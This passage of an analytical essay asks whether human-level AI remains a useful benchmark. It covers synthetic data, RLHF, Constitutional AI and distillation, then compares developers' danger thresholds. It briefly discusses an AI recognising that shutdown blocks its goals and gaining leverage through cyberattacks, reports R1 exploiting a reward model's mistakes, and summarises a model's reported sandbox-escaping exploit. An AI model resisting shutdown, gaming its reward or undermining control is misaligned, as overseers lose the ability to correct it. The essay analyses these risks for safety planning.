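Synthetic data extends the argument to training that looks like ordinary imitation. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version. A model generates solutions, a check removes the wrong ones, the model trains on the rest, and the process repeats a few times. On mathematics and coding problems, Google's PaLM 2 models did significantly better with this method than with fine-tuning on human data alone, and the benefit grew with model size.

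The check is what allows the model to improve on itself. If the model solves problem $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the solutions that survive follow the distribution

$$\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time. If it writes ten solutions, on average three pass a correctness check. All three are correct, so a model that imitated them perfectly would get the problem right every time. An imitator is still limited by its source, but the filtered solutions are more accurate than the model that wrote them. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek filtered samples the same way for R1, using a partly trained version of the model to write the candidates.

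Eventually, a model may need to practise on problems that no person can solve. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that superhuman performance will require this, and that models will have to judge their own answers because people can't. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) warns that taking people out of the process also removes quality control. A model may write a question that makes no sense or give the wrong answer to a good one, and training then spreads the mistake.

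To prevent this, *On-Policy Self-Training* filters the model's questions by how well its separate attempts to answer them agree. It drops questions that seem badly formed and those the model already solves reliably. But agreement is a much weaker test than a proof checker. If a model nearly always gets 78 when it adds the primes below 20, its attempts will agree and still be wrong. Training can then repeat the model's mistakes, much as imitation repeats human ones.

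Sutton is one of the strongest advocates of learning from experience, but he rejects synthetic data as a way to achieve it. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called it "a big mistake," arguing that the world is vastly more complex than any program written to imitate it. Javed, his co-founder at the AI company Oak Lab, added that people still decide which synthetic data is good. To teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, he said, experts would first have to work out what data it needed.

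The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers had built those simulators and corrected them whenever they failed to match real roads. He would rather have an agent learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience.

Part of this disagreement concerns what counts as synthetic data. Silver and Sutton treat AlphaProof's 100 million proofs as experience, because the program produced them by interacting with a proof system that could reject them. They criticise "static" procedures for generating data, which do not improve as the agent does. By that standard, Singh and colleagues' method is closer to experience than to static data, since the model produces new solutions in every round. But Sutton also objects that language models stop learning once people start using them. He agrees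 that machines can learn more than humans know, but he doesn't think current language models are on course to do so.

### Where the argument is weaker

An outcome-based reward doesn't compare the model with a person, but the check behind it may still depend on what people can do.

| Check | What people supply | Can a result beyond human ability earn the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Go | The rules | Yes |
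| Proof checker | The checker and usually the statement to prove | Yes |
| Comparison with a known answer | The answer | Only if the method is new, since someone already has the answer |
| Unit tests | The tests | Yes, if people can test a program they couldn't write |
| Physical measurement | The instruments and the choice of what to measure | Yes, but each result may take a long time |
| Human rating | The judgement | Only if raters recognise that it is better |

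The argument is strongest for Go and formal proofs. It largely fails where the reward is a human rating, because that reward depends on people.

A reliable check isn't always enough either. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command hundreds of units in real time, the game itself determines who won, but DeepMind still began by training its program, AlphaStar, to imitate people. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. After imitation alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players. It then spent 44 days playing against a changing league of other versions of itself and finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

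The human games mattered because random play almost never discovers a good strategy. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. Building aircraft and using them badly will make it lose more often, so training will discourage it from building them, even if skilled use of aircraft would win. Discovering that skill by chance would take a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. AlphaStar therefore learned human strategies first, and its later training penalised it for straying too far from them.

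In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues removed the human data. AlphaStar's rating fell from 1,540 to 149, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0. They tested this on a single map with limited training, so a longer run might have done better. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a clear reward makes human examples unnecessary. With human data, AlphaStar did get well beyond the typical player it had learned from, which supports the claim that starting from human examples need not limit a system to the level of those examples. But ranking above 99.8% of players doesn't show that it could beat the very best.

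Tasks that can't be checked quickly and reliably are a bigger problem. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it was hard to build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing. When another model supplied the reward, R1 could learn to exploit that model's mistakes, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 did not improve much there.

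Silver and Sutton think the world offers plenty of other rewards, including exam results, energy use and profits. They suggest letting users set a goal and then adjusting which measurements count towards it, so that a small amount of human feedback guides a lot of independent learning. This might extend the argument to many more tasks, but it wouldn't make the measurements arrive any faster. In a field like medicine, where measurements take a long time, progress might be slow at every level of ability, with no particular slowdown at human level.

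### From no pause to no safety significance

Even if all the premises hold, they show only that progress need not pause at human level. Whether human level matters for safety also depends on two questions that evidence about training rewards does not settle: how well people can supervise more capable systems, and whether we can learn much about danger by comparing systems with people.

Silver and Sutton don't claim that problem-solving training makes human level unimportant for safety. They expect agents that pursue long-term goals on their own to give people fewer chances to step in, and they warn that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They also see some safety benefits. For example, if an agent's goal turned out to be harmful, people's concern could lead to a correction before the agent did much damage. That safeguard works only if people notice the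 harm, which is harder when they can't follow what the agent is doing, so human ability would still matter there even if AI progress continued past it.

Barnett's forecast also depends on a human comparison, since he defines success as beating every individual mathematician. His argument adds a reason to expect AI to reach human level on different tasks at different times. Safety planners would then have to ask which tasks AI had mastered, and AI research would be among the most important. Barnett did not expect reasoning models to automate all of it within a few years, because much of the work requires experiments. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest that the time needed to act in the physical world and see the results may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

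## The reply that training left pure imitation behind years ago

The cases for and against a slowdown both assume that language models were first trained to imitate people and only later to solve problems. A common reply is that there was never a distinct period of pure imitation. OpenAI was rewarding language models for pleasing human judges in 2020, and by 2022 Anthropic was using one model's judgements to train another. If human level mattered because models only imitated people, that reason no longer applied by the time outcome-based reinforcement learning became important.

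Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, argued that human performance on a task is not an upper bound on a model's performance, a view he believed was fairly widely shared among the people building these models. He gave two reasons. Models train on far more text than any person reads, so they have more to memorise and combine. Many also go through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to give answers people find helpful without anyone demonstrating such answers. He added that people had already taught models to do some simple tasks more accurately than the people themselves could, and cited an experiment on summaries.

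### Judging an answer instead of writing it

RLHF differs from imitation because people only have to recognise a good answer. Someone who couldn't write a clear summary of a long article may still know which of two summaries is clearer.

The mathematics shows how far this can take a model. With the reward $r$, penalty strength $\beta$ and starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ defined as before, the distribution of answers that best satisfies the RLHF objective is

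$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model has copied people who add up the primes below 20 correctly 70% of the time. Raters then compare the answers 77 and 78 and pick 77 nine times out of ten. A standard reward model turns that preference into a score difference of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained model answers 77 about 99.5% of the time. This makes it more accurate than both the people who wrote the answers and a typical rater, because training amplifies whatever most raters prefer.

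But if 60% of raters prefer 78, perhaps because its explanation looks tidier, then by the same calculation the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 51%. RLHF lets a model do better than the people who wrote its examples, but its accuracy still depends on the people who judge its answers.

### Summaries that beat their human models

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this on Reddit posts, which often include a short summary by the person who wrote the post. The team selected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned models to predict those summaries. It then applied RLHF, using nearly 65,000 comparisons by hired labellers between pairs of summaries.

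Labellers compared summaries written by models with those written by Reddit users. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, but preferred those from a model ten times larger that had only imitated the users 43% of the time. They preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for their greater length. Labellers gave that model's summaries a perfect score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human ones.

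The human standard here was low, since Reddit users aren't professional editors. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect as many high-quality human demonstrations for comparison. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the labellers' thousands of hours of careful work, and a model trained to imitate equally careful writing might have achieved part of it.

Their results on news articles give another reason to be wary of human standards. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary in a widely used dataset, and a model trained only by imitation had already surpassed those references. When a model beats a human-written text, the reason may be mainly that the text is weak.

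The experiment also showed how feedback fails. As the team trained an earlier version harder against its reward model, labellers liked its summaries more at first, then less. Eventually the reward model's scores and the labellers' preferences moved in opposite directions. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the summarisation work with a different family of models.

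In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to a much wider range of requests. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, it hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers. The demonstrations covered roughly 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000, with four to nine answers ranked for each prompt. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labellers preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

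These comparisons show that human feedback could improve a general assistant, and labellers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences. But the comparisons were with other models, so they aren't evidence that InstructGPT wrote better answers than people. The labellers who trained the model agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so "human judgement" here was an average over people who often disagreed.

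### Did feedback teach the model anything new?

Some people argue that RLHF never took models far from imitation. A base model has learned to predict many kinds of writers, including careful experts and people posting nonsense. On this view, RLHF mainly selects one of these personas, a helpful and knowledgeable assistant whose abilities the base model already had.

Several facts fit this view. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. More than 96% of the feedback data was in English, yet InstructGPT also became better at following instructions in other languages. It would be surprising if so little training had taught it those languages from scratch. The formula above also fits this view, because it multiplies the probabilities the model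 started with. If the starting model would never give an answer, that answer has a probability of zero, and no reward can raise it.

Still, selection can make a large difference. In the Reddit experiment, feedback brought out whatever ability the base model had, while imitating users' summaries didn't, even in a much larger model.

If RLHF only selects a persona, then models in 2022 were still mostly imitators and the reply is weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a similar dispute. The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that AI models are more than next-token predictors because developers also use fine-tuning and RLHF. Commenters objected that these were additions to a machine that basically works by next-token prediction.

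Neither side of that dispute has to accept human level as a limit. Predicting what many different experts will write may require more knowledge than any one of them has, in which case selecting the right persona could be enough to surpass them. Astral Codex Ten adds that prediction is what shaped a model, which may differ from how the model works. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how its Claude model predicts where a line of text will break, and found that it tracks its position using spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, a method no writer consciously uses. So a model can imitate people's output without copying their method, though this doesn't show that its output will be better than theirs.

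### Models that judge and write for other models

RLHF still needed human raters, whatever its effect on human level as a benchmark. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced many of those raters with a model in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant that wouldn't help people do harm, without having humans label which answers were harmful.

In the first stage, a model answered provocative requests, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised each answer according to a written principle and rewrote it, and the rewrites became training examples. In the second stage, a model chose which of two answers better satisfied a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. These choices trained a reward model for reinforcement learning.

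The reward model learned from 182,831 of these machine comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so a model supplied about 57% of the judgements. Human testers found the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels alone. Bai and colleagues saw this as an extension of RLHF, where the reward already comes from a model of the raters.

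People still wrote the principles, and a model's idea of harm comes from human text. The substitute judge also introduced its own faults. Assistants trained against it for too long became overly harsh, or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost anything provocative.

According to Lambert, models became reliable enough to take over much more of this work around the time of GPT-4, in 2023. The datasets grew accordingly, from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca, an early collection of model-written answers from 2023, to around 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of reasoning examples.

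Distillation no longer has to depend on answers that the teacher has already written. In "on-policy" distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher grades every token $a_t$:

$$\log \pi_T(a_t)-\log \pi_\theta(a_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, each given the text so far. Suppose that after "58 + 19 =" the teacher gives 98% to 77 and 1% to 78, while the student gives them 60% and 30%. If the student writes 77, it gets a score of 0.49. If it writes 78, it gets −3.4. The student learns from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, but its goal is to match the teacher, as in imitation.

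*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek combined its specialist models this way, after training each one with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The final stage has the form of imitation, but the teachers' abilities come partly from rewards. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek introduced no new post-training algorithm for a later model, and attributes essentially all of the improvement to better synthesised tasks, with reference solutions and reward signals, and to better practice environments.

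### Synthetic text in pretraining

Model-written text is now also used in pretraining, the stage most clearly based on imitating people. An early example was Phi-1.5, a small 2023 model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks. *It's All Training* (2026) says that Phi-1.5 matched much larger models, but that relying on a single textbook template made its data prone to losing variety, and that later Phi models brought back selected web text.

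More commonly, a model rephrases existing documents, for instance by turning a web page into questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents synthetic data as a response to developers running out of usable human text. It reports that the Nemotron-CC dataset contains two trillion rephrased tokens, and that several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3 to produce another 2.1 trillion tokens from web pages. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text.

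When a model rephrases human writing, the new text mostly keeps the human knowledge in it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that continued training one model on 10 billion tokens of real web text, synthetic questions and answers made from the same documents, or a mixture of the two. The average test score rose from 0.373 to 0.440 with the web text, 0.441 with the questions and answers, and 0.439 with the mixture. The web text did slightly better on general knowledge and maths, so the researchers used it.

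Synthetic text can have more effect when it adds material the web lacks. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA generated questions and answers from the training portions of many public datasets. In a trial with 100 billion tokens, adding this data raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9, while mathematics scores hardly changed. NVIDIA calls the data "benchmark-oriented", so some of the gain may come from practice with benchmark-style questions.

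The most extreme recent case is SYNTH, the dataset in *It's All Training*. Its makers turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, then trained small models only on this data, with no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In a controlled test, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions than the same design trained on Wikipedia text or educational documents. It did worse than other small models on tests of broad web knowledge. The facts in SYNTH still came from the people who wrote Wikipedia, and the reasoning came from a frontier model that had presumably learned from people in its own training.

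### What developers disclose

These figures show that synthetic data is common, but they don't give its proportion in a typical frontier model's training data. Trinity Large's 8 trillion synthetic tokens would have made up 40% of the 20-trillion-token mix prepared for it if each had been included once, but a developer may discard or repeat any part of what it generates. *It's All Training* says that many frontier laboratories now build their own synthetic datasets and that none of these are public.

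Figures for reinforcement learning's share of computing power vary even more. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), all of that model's post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 0.2%. But the model learned to reason by distillation from the R1 series, and the total presumably leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced those models. The 0.2% may therefore understate how much the model depends on training to solve problems.

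At the other extreme, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an agency blog post, says the coding company Cursor used more computing power for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. The post claims the same is now true at frontier laboratories generally, but a second-hand report about one coding model is weak evidence for that.

Research on small models suggests that devoting a large share of computing power to reinforcement learning can make sense. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 study, estimated that the ideal share of a fixed amount of computing power rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, and the study estimated only what would work best, so it can't supply the figures missing from companies' reports.

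Publishing the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning would still leave questions open, because two companies could each use 30% and train in very different ways. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) recommends that researchers report how they divide this computing power among model size, generating attempts, scoring them and learning from them.

### Can models keep learning from models?

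If models increasingly learn from other models, their mistakes could accumulate, a problem usually called model collapse. *It's All Training* cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, who found that repeatedly training models on model output can reduce the variety of what they produce. Rare facts and styles disappear first, and small errors can grow.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned these proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

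$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

There is then a 37% chance that a model trained only on the new documents has no training data containing the fact. If that happens, later generations can't recover the fact from their predecessors. But if each generation also trains on the original documents, the fact is always available.

Lambert accepts that collapse can happen, but mainly when models train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output. He says developers can largely prevent it by mixing in human data, using several different teacher models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. SYNTH follows similar principles by basing its text on Wikipedia articles and varying the kinds of task.

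Model collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to stall at human level. It could damage a model at any level of ability, and developers know how to reduce the risk. But one of the main remedies is to keep human data in the training mix, which is evidence that synthetic data has not made people's writing unnecessary.

### A difference of degree or of kind

This history weakens the claim that outcome-based training has suddenly made human-level performance useless as a benchmark, because developers had already stopped relying on imitation alone. It doesn't make the benchmark reliable, though. If feedback in 2020 could make a summariser outperform the people it had learned from, their level was already an unreliable guide to how good a trained system would become. Defenders of the benchmark can fairly reply that summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task, and that the InstructGPT models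 still made simple mistakes.

Whether outcome-based training changed anything important depends on which part of the process one looks at.

| Training method | Who writes the answer or text | What decides whether it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | People | Nothing, since training rewards any match with the text |
| Pretraining on rephrased text | A model, working from a human document | Usually a quality filter |
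| RLHF | The model in training | Human preferences, through a reward model |
| Constitutional AI | The model in training | Another model, using principles that people wrote |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training | Agreement with a teacher model |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | The model in training | A verifier |

Training methods differ in degree in how much they rely on people. Some training already used model-written answers by 2020, and every method in the table still draws on human knowledge at some point. Even R1-Zero started from a base model that had learned from human text.

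RLHF differs in kind from outcome-based training in that a person judges the result. Suppose a model writes two proofs, one sound and one with an error so subtle that no rater can find it. Raters pick each proof half the time, so the reward model gives them equal scores. In the formula for RLHF, equal scores leave the relative probabilities of the two proofs unchanged, however long training continues. In outcome-based training, a proof checker gives the sound proof a 1 and the other a 0, so the model becomes more likely to write the sound one.

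Where no reliable verifier exists, as with essays, developers may still have to rely on people's preferences, much as OpenAI did in 2020. The same model can therefore depend on human judgement for essays but hardly at all for proofs. Its developer's total spending on reinforcement learning wouldn't show which abilities depend on human judgement.

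## The case for danger thresholds in place of human level

Some people who work on AI risk think human level was a poor danger line even when models only imitated people, because harm depends on particular abilities, and a system can have those while being worse than people at much else. They would replace it with several danger thresholds, each a specific capability that calls for stronger safeguards. Whether a model learns from people's writing, their ratings or a proof checker affects how capable it can become, but they think it matters little for where to set the thresholds.

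### One phrase for several dangers

People who ask when AI will outperform humans at everything relevant usually have some consequence in mind, such as AI speeding up AI research, taking power from people, transforming the economy or deserving moral consideration. Matching people at everything might be enough for some of these, but none of them seems to require it.

Take research. An AI without a good researcher's sense of which ideas are promising might make up for it by trying all of them at once and sorting the results. Even an AI that couldn't work alone might do enough of the job to matter. If it does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

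$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

With $f=0.8$ and a very large $s$, this is almost 5. So an AI that is useless at a fifth of the work could make research nearly five times as fast, although that fifth would then prevent any further gain.

Human level might not be sufficient to accelerate research dramatically either. An AI with exactly the ability, speed and cost of a human researcher would add as much as one more hire. A dramatic acceleration would have to come from something people lack, such as very broad knowledge or the ability to run as thousands of copies at low cost.

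Human-level performance is also only loosely linked to the risk of takeover. A system doesn't need great intelligence to recognize that it can't pursue a goal after being switched off. Its limiting factor may be a lack of memory between sessions, which developers can fix with ordinary software. An AI that could carry out cyberattacks by itself might already have enough leverage to coerce people, whatever its other weaknesses.

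AI that automated 80% of jobs, or all office work and no physical work, would enormously disrupt the economy while still falling short of people in many ways. Moral status has the weakest connection to human-level performance. Most people think animals deserve some moral consideration, although animals would fail nearly every test that researchers give to AI. A model trained to imitate people may also talk as if it suffers whether or not it does, so higher test scores wouldn't settle whether it has moral status.

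So an AI's failure at some task is reassuring only if the danger depends on that task. For example, people are much better at recognising faces than other objects, but a system could be bad at recognising faces and still be dangerous. The essay *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* makes a similar point about consciousness, which the phrase may bring to mind but an AI wouldn't need in order to do harm.

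"General intelligence", if someone could define it without referring to people, would be easier to defend as a threshold than human level. But a system might acquire a dangerous ability without reasoning well in general. General reasoning may also come in degrees, in which case a system could have enough of it to be dangerous long before it could handle every kind of problem. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further, calling artificial general intelligence a flawed concept and questioning whether even humans are truly general.

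Human level was a better stand-in for danger thresholds when all of them were far off. If three thresholds are 20, 21 and 23 years away, "human level in about 21 years" is a reasonable summary. Nineteen years later, they are one, two and four years away, and anyone who plans for human level in two years will be unprepared for the first.

These arguments show only that AI systems could reach the danger thresholds at different times. If systems reached them all within a few months of each other, human level would remain almost as useful a benchmark, so it matters how machines have overtaken people in practice.

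### Winning without human skills

When a chess program first beat the world's best player, grandmasters very likely still had better intuition about positions. The program won because it could search so many continuations that its weaker intuition didn't matter.

Go programs that could beat the best humans in a normal game had a glaring weakness, something like an inability to count the stones needed to complete a loop. Once people knew about it, intermediate players could exploit it and win. Before that, most people would presumably have said that nobody could become the best player in the world without such a basic skill. AlphaGo Zero was a milder example, since it was slow to learn ladders.

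In both games, the machine had a strength that people don't have, which let it play well without a skill that human players need. An AI might likewise become dangerous without mastering every skill a human criminal or scientist needs, so checking for those skills one by one is an unreliable way to predict danger. The Go example is somewhat reassuring, because the missing skill remained a real weakness that much weaker opponents could exploit once they found it. A dangerous system might have similar gaps, but defenders couldn't count on finding them in time.

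### Why there may be no moment of human level

Genewein and colleagues' point that AI will pass people at different tasks at different times is old. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, noted that a human-level AI built that year would have been much better than people at arithmetic. The phrase "human-level AI" wrongly suggests a machine that competes with people on equal terms.

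The same reasoning gives a rough rule about timing. Let $t_i$ be the date when AI matches people at skill $i$, and let $S$ be the set of skills that some danger requires. Then

$$T_{\text{danger}}=\max_{i\in S}t_i\;\le\;\max_{\text{all }i}t_i=T_{\text{human level}}.$$

Suppose AI matches people at finding software flaws in year 3, at planning long projects in year 5 and at handling laboratory equipment in year 12. Cyberattacks that need only the first two skills become possible in year 5, seven years before the AI has all three. They could come sooner if exceptional skill at finding flaws made up for weaker planning. A danger that needs more than human skill would come after AI matches people at the relevant skills, perhaps even after it reaches full human level.

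The last date also depends on which humans the system is compared with. People often respond to an impressive result by saying that the best human players would still have won. As *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* observes, if human level means being the best at everything, no human has reached it.

### The thresholds that developers use

AI companies have largely adopted the idea of separate thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. The policies share capability thresholds, at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Anthropic calls its original policy a set of "if-then" commitments, under which stronger protections would have to follow if a model exceeded a certain capability.

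OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model is "High" in an area if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Models at either level need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

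Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following on its own.

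| Danger | Developer | What crosses the threshold | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Help given to a novice |
| Weapons | OpenAI, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the production of a biological threat without human intervention | Help given to an expert; none for the second condition |
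| Weapons | Anthropic, non-novel | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Help given to a novice |
| Weapons | Anthropic, novel | Doing what a well-resourced team would otherwise need a world-leading specialist for | Work of a top expert |
| Weapons | Google DeepMind | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Help given to such groups |
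| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, High | Automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | None |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Critical | Turning unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems into working attacks without human intervention, or inventing and executing new attack strategies from a general goal | None |
| Cyberattacks | Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help given to attackers of unstated skill |
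| AI research | OpenAI, High | The same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer | Work of an engineer |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Work of a scientist, or a multiple of 2024 speed |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the rate of AI progress | Work of the whole staff, or a multiple of earlier speed |
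| AI research | Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Past research speed |
| AI research | Google DeepMind, automation | Doing the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Work of a team |
| Loss of control | Anthropic | Enough access, autonomy and capacity for deceit to make sabotage with catastrophic consequences plausible | None |
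| Loss of control | Google DeepMind | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control | None |
| Manipulation | Google DeepMind | Systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | None; people are the targets |

Most of these thresholds mention people, but many have little to do with human-level AI. To decide whether a model gives a novice dangerous help, testers compare what the novice can do with and without it. A model could be much worse than an expert chemist and still cross that threshold. Several of the thresholds for AI research, however, directly compare the system's work with that of engineers, scientists or whole teams.

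Some of these thresholds, like Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, assume that people have the tools of a fixed date. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic imagines a team with access to only the best AI models of 2023.

The companies don't all set thresholds for the same dangers. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has one for manipulation. The same model could therefore cross a threshold at one company but none at another.

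### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Anthropic's changing research thresholds show how hard it is to turn "as good as our researchers" into a test. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The 2026 version instead refers to Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff, or to a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly caused by automation.

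In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, or $9^2=81$ times. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If OpenAI's normal rate were also 9 times a year, and the faster pace lasted a whole year, the gain would be $9^5$, or about 59,000 times. OpenAI's speed test is much harder to pass, even allowing for different starting points.

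Neither speed strictly requires an AI that can do everything a researcher does. By the formula for partial automation, work would go twice as fast if an AI did half of it instantly, and five times as fast if the AI did four-fifths of it instantly. But Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on other inputs.

In July 2026 Anthropic specified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it, so that the overall rate stayed constant or fell. It reasons that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on different sides of this part of the threshold, depending on how fast the rest of the field was moving. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

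Google DeepMind can judge a model's ability to automate AI research more easily than its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. In those areas, outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the developer did when testing it. But Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to automate AI research, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence.

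These tests also limit cost. Anthropic allows AI to cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaces, while Google requires roughly equal cost. Grace's earlier title included the same kind of condition in the phrase "at-human-cost". A system that could replace a research team, but only at a thousand times the price, wouldn't yet change how anyone did research.

### Cybersecurity crosses first

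In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By 7 August it could no longer rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed that threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Its first Critical model came about seven months after its first High one.

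The evidence came from hacking tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on it, Astra also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

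Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI called for stronger protection without having to decide whether Astra matched people at writing novels, or even at AI research. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which announced the release on 3 September, again described Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. This is good evidence that a company can act on a single dangerous ability. But it is one case, judged mainly by the company that built the model, and it doesn't show the order in which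 models will reach the other thresholds.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 framework thought the Critical level for cybersecurity sounded extremely high, and also worried that the High level requires a model to automate attacks. AI might make human hackers far more effective before it could automate their work, and a threshold based only on automation could miss this. The High level for weapons does count help given to novices, but it doesn't specify how many the model has to help. If a million people had the relevant basic training, the number of potential attackers could range from 100, if the model helped 0.01% of them, to a million, if it helped them all.

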